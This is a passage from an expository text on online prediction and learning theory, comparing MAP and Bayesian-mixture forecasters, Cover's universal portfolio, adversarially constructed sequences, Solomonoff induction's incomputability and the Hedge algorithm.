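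In the first round there is a tie, so the MAP bettor follows Fair, and the opponent plays 0. Low gave this bit a probability of 0.9 against Fair's 0.5, so Low now leads by a factor of 1.8. The MAP bettor switches to Low, which gives a 1 a probability of only 0.1, and the opponent plays 1. This puts Low at 0.36 times Fair's weight. Two more 0s bring Low back to 1.17 times Fair's weight, and the opponent plays another 1. High never leads. The first 20 bits are

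01001000100010010001.

The MAP bettor follows Fair on every 0, which leaves wealth unchanged, and follows Low on every 1, which multiplies wealth by 0.2. The table shows each bettor's wealth after each of the six 1s.

| After round | Zeros | Ones | MAP bettor | Mixture bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.420 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.424 |
| 13 | 9 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.439 |
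| 16 | 11 | 5 | 0.00032 | 0.402 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.000064 | 0.413 |

The MAP bettor is left with 0.2^6 = 0.000064 of the money. The mixture bettor has the average of what followers of Fair, Low and High would have. A follower of Fair still has 1, a follower of Low has 1.8^14 · 0.2^6 = 0.24, and a follower of High has almost nothing, so the average is about 0.41. The mixture bettor's fortune can't fall below a third on any sequence, because the third of the money that is bet according to Fair is never lost.

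Someone who followed Low throughout this sequence would always have between 0.2 and 1.8 times the starting money, because the gains on the 0s roughly offset the losses on the 1s. The MAP bettor takes the losses without the gains, because Low becomes the most probable hypothesis only after a run of 0s, when its follower has already made the money, and the opponent immediately plays a 1. The mixture bettor starts with a third of the bankroll following Low, so that part grows during the 0s.

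This is why the MAP bettor's regret grows linearly. A 1 cuts Low's weight relative to Fair's by a factor of 5, and each 0 raises it by a factor of 1.8, so about 2.7 zeros on average offset each 1. The opponent can therefore play a 1 about once every 3.7 rounds forever. Each 1 costs the MAP bettor log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, while a follower of Fair loses nothing, so the regret relative to Fair grows by about 0.62 bits per round. After 1,000 rounds and 268 ones, the MAP bettor has less than 10^−187 of the starting money. The mixture's regret never exceeds log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.

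Adding more coins to the list would help the mixture, but it wouldn't protect the MAP bettor from this kind of opponent. Six of the 20 bits are 1s, so a bettor who used a coin with a bias of 0.3 would have finished with 5.2 times the starting money. The mixture lost 59 per cent because that coin isn't on the list. For any fixed finite list, though, the opponent can pick two neighbouring coins and keep the frequency of 1s near the value at which they fit equally well. The MAP bettor then alternates between them and follows the worse one each time. If the neighbours are closer together, the bettor loses less at each switch, but the regret still grows linearly.

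### The most that the MAP bettor can gain

A sequence can also favor the MAP bettor, but only up to a limit. If w₁ is the largest prior weight on the list, then on every sequence

V_MAP ≤ V_M / w₁.

For the proof, let r(x) again be the largest value of w(h) · h(x) over all hypotheses. When bit b occurs, the product for the current MAP hypothesis ĥ changes from r(x) to r(x) · ĥ(b | x). The new maximum is at least this large, so each round multiplies r by at least ĥ(b | x). Since r starts at w₁, the product of all the MAP bettor's forecasts is at most r(x) / w₁. The maximum r(x) is one term of the sum M(x), so the product of forecasts is at most M(x) / w₁. Multiplying by 2^n gives the result.

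With three equally weighted coins, the MAP bettor can never have more than three times the mixture bettor's money, but can fall behind without limit. On the list of 1,024 hypotheses, the MAP bettor reaches the largest possible lead when hypothesis 1 is true.

The proof also shows that the linear regret comes from choosing a hypothesis again every round and betting on it before the next bit arrives. Someone who instead sees the whole string first and then encodes it with the best single hypothesis needs −log₂ r(x) bits, which exceeds any hypothesis's own log loss by at most log₂(1/w), the same bound as for the mixture.

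### Cover's universal portfolio

The same argument works for investors. In *Universal Portfolios*, a version of a 1991 paper, Cover (1996) considers investors who divide their money among stocks. He makes no statistical assumptions about prices, so crashes like those of 1929 and 1987 are possible. His standard of comparison is the constant rebalanced portfolio, a strategy that keeps the same distribution of wealth among the stocks from one period to the next (Blum and Kalai, *Universal Portfolios With and Without Transaction Costs*). For example, an investor who wants half in each of two stocks sells some of whichever has done better and buys the other.

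Cover's universal portfolio starts with equal amounts in every stock. Each later day, it holds the average of all constant rebalanced portfolios, weighted by how much money each would have made so far. Its wealth is exactly the average of theirs. Cover explains this by imagining one manager for each portfolio, who all invest separately and pool their money at the end. The dividing and pooling happen only on paper.

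There are infinitely many portfolios, so no single one has a positive weight, and the inequality with w gives no useful bound. But portfolios close to the best one do almost as well. Suppose there are two stocks and n days, and consider every portfolio that has n/(n + 1) of its money in the best portfolio and the rest divided between the stocks in any way. Each day, such a portfolio's wealth is multiplied by at least n/(n + 1) times the best portfolio's growth factor, so after n days it has more than a third as much money. These portfolios make up 1/(n + 1) of the whole range, so the universal portfolio has at least about 1/(3n) of the best portfolio's wealth when n is large. Cover proves a sharper result under mild conditions, in which the fraction is roughly a constant divided by √n for two stocks, and each extra stock adds another factor of √n to the denominator. This reduction is small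 compared with exponential growth in wealth over many days.

In *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, Cover and Ordentlich weight the portfolios differently and obtain a bound that holds for any sequence of prices. For two stocks, the regret after n days is at most ½ log₂(n + 1) + 1 bits. After 1,000 days this is about 6 bits, so the investor has at least about 1/63 of what the best constant rebalanced portfolio made. Cover and Ordentlich concede that an opponent could design prices to make the investor hold the worst stocks every day. The bound holds even then, so such prices must also limit what the best constant rebalanced portfolio can earn.

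Betting on bits is a special case in which one asset doubles each day and the other becomes worthless. A portfolio with 30 per cent in the asset "1" corresponds to a coin with a bias of 0.3. Cover and Ordentlich find that this kind of betting is essentially the worst case for their bound. On the 20 bits above, Cover's universal portfolio ends with 1.29 times its starting money, while the best constant rebalanced portfolio ends with 5.2 times. An investor who uses whichever portfolio has done best so far goes broke in the second round, because after a single 0 the best past portfolio has everything on 0, and the next bit is a 1.

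When prices stay away from zero, the damage from following the best past option depends on what the options are. Suppose stock A rises by a factor of √2 on the first day and stock B falls by the same factor. Each day after that, one stock doubles and the other halves, alternating, with B doubling first. An investor who always moves into the stock with the best record loses half their money every day from the second day on. One who splits the money equally at the start and never trades, which is the mixture of the two stocks, has 1.06 times the original sum at the end of every day. An investor who follows the best past rebalanced portfolio loses money at first but then recovers. The daily factors from the second day are 0.5, 0.75, 0.96 and 1.08, and they approach 1.25 as the chosen portfolio approaches an equal split. As with the coins, the lasting harm comes from switching between very different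 options.

Cover also tried his method on real prices from the New York Stock Exchange over the 22 years to 1985. Iroquois Brands rose by a factor of 8.9 and Kin Ark by 4.1. He approximated the full range of portfolios with 21 of them. The best, with 55 per cent in Iroquois, grew by a factor of 73.6, and the universal portfolio by 38.7. The inequality guaranteed only 1/21 of 73.6, or 3.5, but the universal portfolio did much better because many of the other portfolios also did well. With IBM and Coca-Cola, whose prices moved together, it barely beat the stocks themselves. Cover picked the first pair for its volatility and ignored trading costs, so these results are more useful as an illustration of the theorem than as a prediction of profits.

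### Forecasting with the best fit so far

Statisticians often forecast with a family of distributions, such as all bell curves with variance 1, by picking the member that best fits the outcomes so far and using it to predict the next one. Information theorists call this a plug-in code. In *Following the Flattened Leader*, Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij add a fictitious first outcome to the data to avoid infinite losses at the start, and they note that the member picked this way is the MAP choice for a suitable prior. Results about plug-in codes therefore also apply to the MAP rule when the hypotheses lie close together.

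For bell curves with variance 1, the best fit is the one centred on the average of the past outcomes. Its regret relative to the best single curve in hindsight is

½ · Σ (x_t − m_t)² / t,

where x_t is the outcome at step t and m_t is the forecast, the average of the earlier outcomes. (The logarithms are natural from here on.) If the outcomes are independent with variance σ², the squared misses average about σ², and the regret grows like (σ²/2) · ln n. The mixture over the same curves forecasts with a slightly wider bell curve, whose variance is about 1 + 1/n, because the average may be off. This small change is enough to make its regret grow like ½ · ln n whatever σ² is.

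Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, prove a general version for exponential families with one parameter, which include coins of unknown bias, Poisson counts and these bell curves. The expected regret of the plug-in code grows like (c/2) · ln n, where c is the actual variance of the data divided by the variance under the family member closest to the truth. A mixture's regret grows like (1/2) · ln n. If the variance of the data is four times what the model assumes, then after 10,000 outcomes the plug-in code's regret is about 18 and the mixture's about 5, apart from constants. If the model is right, the two regrets grow at the same rate, and if the data vary less than the model assumes, the plug-in code does better. Kotłowski and colleagues report that no other way of picking a single member brings the coefficient down to 1/2 in general.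 They consider this a serious defect for comparing models, since one can't then assume that each of them is right.

In *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation* (2011), Kotłowski and Grünwald examine the worst case, making no assumption about the source. They prove that forecasting with the best fit is suboptimal, and that their guarantee for it requires the data to stay within limits. The best possible worst-case regret for a family with k parameters grows like (k/2) · ln n. Kotłowski and Grünwald's 2012 slides, *Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in Log-loss Prediction*, describe the plug-in code's multiplier of ln n as "much larger" than k/2.

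The formula for bell curves shows why the limits matter. If no miss is larger than B, the regret is at most about (B²/2) · ln n, which is logarithmic but has a large multiplier when B is large. If an opponent chooses outcomes that alternate between √t and −√t, every term of the sum is about 1 and the regret is about n/2. The mixture's regret on that sequence stays close to ½ · ln n, because with a bell-curve prior it depends only on the number of outcomes and their final average, which stays near zero.

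Mixtures reach the optimal regret of (k/2) · ln n for exponential families if the average of the data stays away from the edge of the possible range. *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) extends this to curved exponential families, whose distributions form a curved surface inside a larger family. On some sequences, its strategy has negative regret, meaning that it beats the best member of the curved family.

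The problem is much milder for coins. The variance of a bit depends only on its probability, so c is always 1. Smoothing can even make the two rules identical. If every bias θ has equal weight, the mixture's forecast after n bits is (number of 1s + 1) / (n + 2). The MAP rule gives the same forecast if its prior density is proportional to θ(1 − θ). A MAP bettor with this prior over all possible biases survives the 20 bits and makes the same 1.29 as Cover's universal portfolio.

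For other families, Kotłowski and Grünwald's 2011 paper gives a fix that achieves the optimal rate. Before each forecast, the predictor adds each possible next outcome to the data in turn, finds the best fit again, and rescales the resulting values to sum to 1. After a single 0, for instance, the best-fitting coin gives a 1 no chance, but with a hypothetical 1 added, the best fit is a fair coin. Dynamic MDL similarly repeats its search for each possible next bit.

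Kotłowski and colleagues' "flattened" predictor needs less computation, about as much as the best-fitting distribution. It starts from that distribution, raises the probability of outcomes far from the expected one, and lowers the probability of those close to it. The correction shrinks as the data accumulate, and when the outcomes are bounded, the worst-case regret again grows like (k/2) · ln n. The flattened forecast generally lies slightly outside the family, so it isn't the forecast of any single hypothesis.

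## Sequences constructed to contradict the predictor

The 20 bits that ruined the MAP bettor came from an opponent who worked out which hypothesis was leading and chose bits to contradict it. The same method works against any predictor whose forecasts the opponent can foresee. In an adversarial sequence, the opponent chooses each bit after working out the predictor's forecast for it.

Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked a mailing list whether Solomonoff's method does nearly as well as every computable rival on every sequence. In the discussion, David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University, described two relevant sequences, which he calls red herring sequences. In the first, each bit is the opposite of the one the MAP hypothesis predicts, and in the second, each bit is the one to which the mixture assigns the lower probability.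 Here, if a forecast is exactly 1/2, the predictor guesses 1 and the next bit is 0.

The two sequences can differ from the start. In the earlier example, hypothesis A has weight 0.4 and predicts 1, while B and C have weight 0.3 each and predict 0. The MAP rule guesses 1, so its opponent plays 0. The mixture assigns 1 a probability of only 0.4, so its opponent plays 1.

### A learner that can't predict 010101

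The equally weighted mixture over coins of every bias, introduced earlier, gives a 1 a probability of (number of 1s + 1) / (n + 2) after n bits. Its forecast for a 1 starts at 1/2, so the opponent plays 0. The forecast falls to 1/3, and the opponent plays 1. The forecast is then back at 1/2, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence, 010101..., is easy to predict. Yet after 100 bits, someone who guesses by this forecast has been wrong 100 times, and a proportional bettor has 12 per cent of the starting money.

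Adding the hypothesis "alternate 0 and 1" to the list lets the predictor learn this sequence. But the predictor with the longer list is also a program, so the same method produces another sequence that contradicts it.

Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal logic of induction. Putnam's essay, *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic*, appeared in the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap*. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Sterkenburg writes that Putnam took Carnap to be aiming at a "universal learning machine". In a later chapter, Sterkenburg reduces the argument to a conflict between requiring the predictor's forecasts to converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence and requiring the predictor itself to be computable.

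No predictor can satisfy both. If a predictor is computable, a program can run it on the bits so far and print a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The forecasts never converge to the correct bits, and the log loss is at least 1 bit per round. The program that prints the sequence is itself a hypothesis with no loss at all, so the regret grows without limit. (If a program can only approximate the forecasts, it can calculate each one to within 0.1 and print a bit with a probability below 0.6, which still costs the predictor more than 0.7 bits.)

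The contradicting program consists of the predictor's code plus a few extra lines. A predictor that takes 10,000 bits to write down therefore fails on a sequence that takes slightly more than 10,000 bits to describe.

### Scriven's chooser and the reply by Lewis and Richardson

The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagines someone who cares more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option they choose. This person knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what it implies. If the information implies that they will choose a certain option, they choose another. The predictor's information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

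Copying the prediction and then defying it works better than choosing at random, because with n options the predictor will still be right about a random choice one time in n. Scriven adds that statistical predictions can also be defied. If the predictor concludes that the person will choose from the first half of the options 30 per cent of the time, the person can do so 70 per cent of the time.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on human unpredictability*, point out that the predictor gains nothing by making a prediction and then reversing it, because the avoider copies and defies whatever prediction the predictor finally settles on. But they reject Scriven's conclusion because his proof needs both sides to finish their calculations, and how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. Against any given avoider, some predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and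 against any given predictor, some avoider can. It doesn't follow that the two can ever both finish against each other.

Lewis and Richardson call this hidden assumption the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it. Scriven wanted to show that there is one avoider that no predictor can predict. Without the premise, he has shown only that for every predictor there is an avoider it can't predict. Lewis and Richardson also consider the case where neither the avoider nor the predictor has a limit on calculation. Without the premise, both must then calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

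Every computable predictor has a computable sequence of bits that contradicts it, but no computable sequence contradicts every computable predictor, because the program that prints the sequence can also be used to predict it.

Philosophers still discuss Scriven's problem as "the paradox of predictability". Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device that receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, red or green, and turns on the other. A being that knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, and can calculate without limit, still can't give the device a correct prediction. An observer outside the universe could predict which light turns on, because the device would never receive the prediction. One proposed explanation for the being's failure is that no program can calculate what the laws imply. Dorst objects that this doesn't explain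 the failure in a universe where a program can.

### The elusive model paradox

Dowe arrived at the idea independently and published it in 2008. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces its history and lists his versions. In the first, the next number in a sequence of integers is one larger than the best available inference about it. Dowe later used bits, and he named the puzzle the elusive model paradox. In the mailing-list discussion, he names others who presented forms of the idea, including the statistician A. P. Dawid, around 1985, and Solomonoff, in papers from 2009 and 2010.

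For the MAP rule over all computable sequences, the paradox goes as follows.

1. The predictor follows the most probable program that fits the data, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. On any computable sequence, it makes only finitely many errors.
3. Some program can calculate the predictor's next guess from the bits so far.
4. A slightly longer program can then calculate each guess and print the opposite bit, so the red herring sequence is computable.
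5. By step 2, the predictor eventually guesses every bit of the red herring sequence correctly.
6. By construction, the predictor guesses every bit of it wrongly.

The program that prints the sequence should be its best model. But as soon as that program became the most probable hypothesis, the sequence would depart from the program's predictions.

Step 3 must be the false step, because step 1 is a definition and step 2 follows from the earlier bound of 1/w − 1 errors. Finding the shortest program that fits requires knowing which shorter programs will never print another bit. No general procedure can determine this, because it is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

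Dowe wanted to prove Turing's result in another way. Suppose a program could solve the halting problem. A predictor could then go through all programs in order of length, skip those that contradict the data or never print the next bit, and guess what the first remaining program prints. This is the MAP rule of step 1, so the predictor would learn every computable sequence. But the predictor would also be computable, so its red herring sequence would be a computable sequence that it fails to learn, which is a contradiction. Therefore no program solves the halting problem.

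The same six steps apply to a computable predictor, but in its case step 3 is true and step 2 must be false. There is always a computable sequence that it doesn't learn. Solomonoff concluded that "any complete prediction method must be incomputable" (quoted by Brand and Dowe), where a complete method is one that eventually finds any regularity.

### Predictors that no program can compute

No program computes the Solomonoff mixture's forecasts, so its red herring sequence is not computable either. The guarantee that the mixture learns every computable sequence therefore doesn't apply to this sequence, and there is no contradiction.

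A program can approximate M(x) from below by running ever more programs for ever longer and adding up the weights of those whose output begins with x, but Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the mixture's forecasts from below. Suppose one could. Another program could then print 1s until it found that the mixture gave a further 1 a probability above 1/2, print a 0, and start again. Each run of 1s would end, because the sequence that continued with 1s forever is computable, and on it the mixture's probability for a further 1 would eventually pass 1/2. The program would therefore print a computable sequence on which the mixture repeatedly gives a 1 a probability above 1/2 just before a 0. This contradicts the mixture's convergence on every computable sequence.

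A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right forecast, but nobody can tell from the estimates how close they are. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who has to forecast today must stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is using a computable predictor, and some computable sequence contradicts it. If no program could make that decision, it is misleading to say that the ideal predictor is within reach of computation.

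More powerful predictors have the same problem. If a predictor can use an oracle for the halting problem, the same construction produces a sequence that contradicts its predictions and can be computed with that oracle.

### Why the mixture's forecasts approach one half

Let x be the first n bits of the sequence that contradicts the Solomonoff mixture M. M assigns each bit a probability of at most 1/2 given the bits before it, so M(x) is at most 2^−n.

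It can't be much smaller. Ebtekar points out that one program for x is simply "print this string" followed by the string. If the instruction takes c bits, the program is n + c bits long, and it contributes 2^−(n+c) to M(x). Therefore

2^−c ≤ 2^n · M(x) ≤ 1.

If the mixture assigns probability 1/2 − e to the bit the opponent plays, that round multiplies the middle quantity by 1 − 2e. The product never falls below 2^−c, so the values of e add up to at most c · (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35c, over the whole infinite sequence. With c = 10, the total is less than 3.47, so the forecast differs from 1/2 by more than 0.01 in at most 346 rounds.

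The sequence also looks random when tested against any computable hypothesis. For any hypothesis h, w(h) · h(x) is at most M(x), and so at most 2^−n. A bettor who bets according to h from the start therefore never has more than 1/w(h) times the starting money.

The argument doesn't determine when the 346 rounds occur, and it requires the list to contain a program that copies any string, or the equivalent "fair coin" hypothesis. An equal-weight mixture of two coins with biases of 0.1 and 0.9 has no such hypothesis. The sequence that contradicts this mixture is again 010101..., and the mixture's probability for a 1 alternates between 0.5 and 0.18 forever.

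The argument also doesn't show that the Solomonoff mixture's forecasts converge on other sequences. Suppose a fraction f of the bits are 1s. Ebtekar uses a more efficient code to show that if the forecasts for a 1 converge, they must converge to f. But they might instead stay near 0 before each 0 and near f before each 1. They would then add up to about n · f² after n bits instead of n · f. With f = 0.3, the mixture would expect about 9 1s per hundred bits, while 30 occur. A predictor with access to these forecasts could predict every bit. Ebtekar leaves open whether any sequence behaves this way.

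### Three games against a rival

Whether a computable rival can beat the mixture on an arbitrary sequence depends on the scoring. Consider three games.

In the first, each player states a probability for the next bit and scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurs. By the bound on log loss, the mixture never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind a computable rival with weight w. This holds even on the sequence that contradicts the mixture, and even if the rival's programmer knows how the opponent chooses the bits.

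The second game is the even-odds betting described earlier, in which both players start with the same bankroll and can't go below zero. Every stake corresponds to a forecast, so this game is equivalent to the first, and the mixture bettor always has at least w times as much money as the rival. On the mixture bettor's own red herring sequence, with c = 10, its bankroll never rises above the starting amount or falls below 1/1,024 of it.

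In the third game, each player guesses the next bit, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. Players can go into debt. The player who uses the mixture guesses the more probable bit, is wrong in every round of the sequence that contradicts the mixture, and so loses a million dollars in a million rounds. This player's expected total winnings over the infinite game, calculated from the mixture's own forecasts, are less than 7 dollars.

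A rival needs no skill to do better than the predictor. Suppose one player always guesses 0 and another always guesses 1. Whenever one loses a dollar, the other wins a dollar, so at any moment at least one of them is not in debt.

Forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5001 get nearly the same log score, but they produce opposite guesses, and in the third game that difference costs a dollar. The player also can't decline a bet, just as people can't abstain from some real decisions.

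Every deterministic guesser shares the mixture's weakness. In the discussion that Ebtekar began, Tor Lattimore noted that each such guesser has a sequence on which it is wrong in every round, while one of the two constant guessers is wrong in at most half of the rounds. A player who is allowed to randomize can avoid this problem.

### The MAP rule in the same games

The MAP rule also loses every round of the third game on its own red herring sequence. Its results in the first two games depend on its hypotheses.

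If they are all deterministic, the opponent's first bit makes the log loss infinite and takes the whole bankroll.

Adding probabilistic hypotheses to the list may only delay the MAP bettor's ruin. Suppose "fair coin" has weight 0.8 and "only 0s" has weight 0.2, with ties going to the fair coin. The MAP bettor follows "fair coin" for three rounds and bets nothing, while the opponent plays three 0s. "Only 0s" is then more probable, so the MAP bettor stakes everything on a fourth 0. The opponent plays a 1, and the MAP bettor loses everything. The mixture bettor still has 80 per cent of the starting money.

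If every hypothesis is a coin that can land either way, the MAP bettor never loses all its money, but its money can shrink exponentially. The earlier 20 bits, 01001000100010010001, are the first 20 bits of the red herring sequence for the MAP rule with three equally weighted coins of bias 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For the mixture of the same coins, the red herring sequence is 010101 and so on. The table shows how each rule does on the first 20 bits of both sequences.

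| Sequence | MAP rule, bankroll | Mixture, bankroll | MAP rule, dollar game | Mixture, dollar game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the MAP rule | 0.000064 | 0.41 | −20 | +4 |
| Contradicts the mixture | 0.2 | 0.33 | −2 | −20 |

In the dollar game, each rule fails completely on the sequence constructed to contradict it and does tolerably well on the other. In the bankroll game, the mixture ends with more money on both sequences. The MAP rule's losses on the second sequence come from a single bet. After the first 0, the rule switches to the coin with bias 0.1, the next bit is a 1, and it loses four fifths of its money. From then on the fair coin is the most probable hypothesis, so the rule stops betting.

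### The busy beaver sequence

A sequence can be uncomputable without being constructed to contradict a predictor. Let BB(k) be the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with k states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and the function eventually exceeds every computable function. Consider the sequence that consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, and so on. No program can print it, because counting the 1s in each block of the output would be a way to compute BB.

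The sequence reaches its fifth 0 at bit 47,177,010. A simple computable rival can give a 0 at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1)². Up to that point, the 1s add less than 1 bit in total to the rival's log loss, and the five 0s add about 85. The mixture's log loss is therefore at most 86 bits plus log₂(1/w), where w is the rival's weight in the mixture. Each wrong guess in the dollar game adds at least 1 bit to the mixture's log loss. If w is 2^−50, the mixture therefore makes at most 136 wrong guesses and wins more than 47 million dollars.

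The MAP rule over deterministic programs does worse in the first two games. Every program it follows must eventually contradict the sequence, and the rule then incurs infinite log loss and loses its whole bankroll. To avoid this, its list would need to include hypotheses like the rival's, which always give 0 a positive probability, and one of these would need to be the most probable whenever a 0 occurred.

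One objection to the mixture uses this sequence but concerns the probability that another 0 will ever appear, rather than the prediction of the next bit. According to the objection, the probability that the mixture assigns to another 0 gets arbitrarily close to zero during long runs of 1s, while a mathematician who suspects that the sequence is uncomputable keeps hers above some fixed level.

The mathematician's answer must be consistent with her other forecasts. The probability that a 0 will ever come is the limit of the probabilities that it will come within a thousand bits, a million bits and so on, so she can't be confident that a 0 will come while considering it unlikely within every finite horizon. If she gives an endless run of 1s any positive probability, her probability of another 0 must fall towards zero as the run continues.

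If she instead rules out an endless run, and a program can calculate her forecasts, then a program can also calculate a horizon within which she is 99.9 per cent sure of seeing a 0. The busy beaver function grows so fast that infinitely many runs outlast any such horizon, and each of those runs adds about 10 bits to her loss.

If her forecasts are coherent and computable, they are already one of the hypotheses in the mixture, so she can't gain more than a constant in the log-score game. She may still be right that another 0 is coming. One could give the mixture a separate sequence that records, for each completed run, whether another 0 came. Every entry would be "yes", and the mixture would soon learn to predict that.

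### A game between a copier and an avoider

The opponent in these examples knows the predictor's rule, while the predictor knows nothing about the opponent. Brand and Dowe put the two on the same footing in a game of iterated matching pennies. In each round both players choose a bit. The copier wins if the bits match, and the avoider wins if they differ. Before the next round, both players see the record of which earlier rounds matched. A strategy is a rule that gives a bit for every possible record, and a player's payoff is the long-run share of rounds won. (If the share never settles, the payoff is the average of its upper and lower limits.)

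If both players can toss coins, the best either can guarantee is to win half the rounds by choosing at random. Brand and Dowe instead restrict what the chosen strategies can compute.

Suppose first that each strategy must be a program that always halts with an answer, and that a player may pick one at random from any probability distribution over these programs. This game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players choose, at least one of them could do better by switching.

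To prove this, suppose the copier knows the avoider's distribution. All possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so some finite list contains the avoider's program with probability at least 0.999. The copier builds that list into its own program, which copies the first entry's output until it loses a round, then switches to the second, and so on. This is a crude version of the MAP rule. If the avoider's program is on the list, the copier loses only finitely many rounds, so its expected payoff is at least 0.999. The avoider can use the same method against any distribution of the copier's, reversing each bit. Each player can therefore always find a strategy with an expected payoff of at least 0.999 against the other's current strategy, so no pair of strategies is stable.

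The result changes if the programs don't have to halt. A strategy is then any Turing machine, and its bit is 1 if the machine halts and accepts the record, and 0 if it rejects the record or runs forever. The copier has one strategy that beats every avoider. It counts the rounds it has lost so far, d, and runs machine number d from a list of all Turing machines. A program can produce this list because it doesn't have to leave out the machines that fail to halt. If the avoider is using machine number 1,000, the copier loses at most 1,000 rounds in the infinite game.

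The avoider can't use this method in reverse. To contradict a machine that runs forever, it would have to answer 1, which it could do only after determining that the machine never halts. The copier doesn't need to determine this, because it runs forever too and the game counts both answers as 0. Giving both players an oracle for the halting problem doesn't help the avoider, because the same difficulty returns for machines that use the oracle.

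Brand and Dowe note that a Turing machine can therefore learn every computable sequence in this setting. This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's conclusion about computable methods, because their learner doesn't have to halt. Nobody could use it to forecast in practice, since a person waiting for its next bit could never be sure that the answer was 0.

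## Fixed stakes and random choice among hypotheses

In the one-dollar guessing game, a mixture that assigns probability 0.501 to a 1 makes the same guess as one that assigns it 0.999. Averaging over hypotheses makes the forecast more moderate, but the rules still require a definite guess, which an opponent can foresee. At a fixed stake, the mixture is therefore as vulnerable to such an opponent as the MAP rule is.

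A player who guesses by tossing a coin is wrong in only half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. But this player learns nothing, and would still be wrong about 5,000 times on a sequence of 10,000 zeros. A good method has to learn from past rounds while staying hard for the opponent to predict.

### Following the leader

In online learning, an expert is any rule that predicts a bit in each round, and researchers don't assume that any expert is right. The simplest way to use a list of experts, called following the leader, is to copy the one with the fewest errors so far.

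It is the MAP rule for a particular set of hypotheses. For each expert i, let hypothesis i be that the expert is right except for noise, so that each bit differs from the expert's prediction with probability ε, independently of the others. The noise rate ε is below 1/2 and is the same for every expert. If expert i has made L_i errors in n rounds, its hypothesis gives the data a probability of ε^(L_i) · (1 − ε)^(n − L_i). The posterior weight is therefore proportional to

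w_i · e^(−η·L_i), where η = ln((1 − ε)/ε),

because the factor (1 − ε)^n is common to all the hypotheses and cancels. If the prior weights are equal, the MAP hypothesis belongs to the expert with the fewest errors, and its more probable bit is the one that expert predicts. If they are unequal, the MAP rule picks the expert with the smallest L_i + ln(1/w_i)/η, so an expert with a low prior weight starts with a handicap.

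Following the leader works well when the data are not chosen adversarially. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) prove in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* that the strategy's regret is at most the number of times another expert overtakes the leader. If each round is an independent draw from the same distribution and one expert is better on average than the rest, the leader is almost surely overtaken only finitely many times.

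Following the leading expert can fail completely against an opponent. Take two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", and suppose the player guesses 1 when they are tied. The opponent plays 0. "Always 0" now leads, so the player guesses 0 and the opponent plays 1, which ties the experts. The sequence is again 010101..., and after 10,000 rounds the player has been wrong 10,000 times, while each expert has been wrong 5,000 times. Tossing a coin to settle ties would only reduce the player's errors to about 7,500, because one expert clearly leads in every second round.

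### Exponential weights

The standard remedy is an algorithm called exponential weights, or Hedge. With K experts and T rounds, it works as follows.

1. Give every expert a weight of 1/K.
2. In each round, draw one expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and guess the bit that this expert predicts.
3. After seeing the bit, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η), and go back to step 2.

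The number η is the learning rate. After L_i errors, expert i has weight e^(−η·L_i)/K, the same formula as for the noisy hypotheses above. The algorithm therefore draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior over those hypotheses. If η is very large, nearly all the weight is on the leader, and the algorithm reduces to following the leader. If η is close to zero, the algorithm hardly learns.

With η = √(8 ln K / T), the expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most

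√(T · ln K / 2)

on every sequence. The proof follows the total weight W, without rescaling, from its starting value of 1.

- Let p be the share of the weight on experts that are wrong in a given round, which is also the probability that the player is wrong. The round multiplies W by 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)). By a standard inequality due to Hoeffding, this is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8).
- Let P be the sum of these probabilities, the expected number of errors. After T rounds, W is at most e^(−ηP + η²T/8).
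- W is also at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL)/K, where L is that expert's number of errors.
- Comparing the two limits gives P ≤ L + (ln K)/η + ηT/8. The chosen η makes the last two terms equal, and their sum is the bound.

For the two constant experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0235, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 2.3 per cent. The bound is √(10,000 · 0.693 / 2), or about 59. The better expert makes at most 5,000 errors, so the player's expected number of errors is at most 5,059, whereas following the leader could lead to 10,000. On the sequence 010101..., the player's expected number is about 5,029. When one expert has made one fewer error than the other, the algorithm follows it with probability 0.506, so the opponent gains very little by choosing the outcome that expert gets wrong.

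No method can do much better than this. If the opponent tosses a fair coin for every bit, any player is wrong 5,000 times on average, while the better of the two constants is wrong only about 4,960 times. Regret of order √T is therefore unavoidable at a fixed stake, whereas Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's regret under log loss stays below a constant. The regret per round at a fixed stake still goes to zero, and the bound for a million rounds is about 0.06 per cent of that number.

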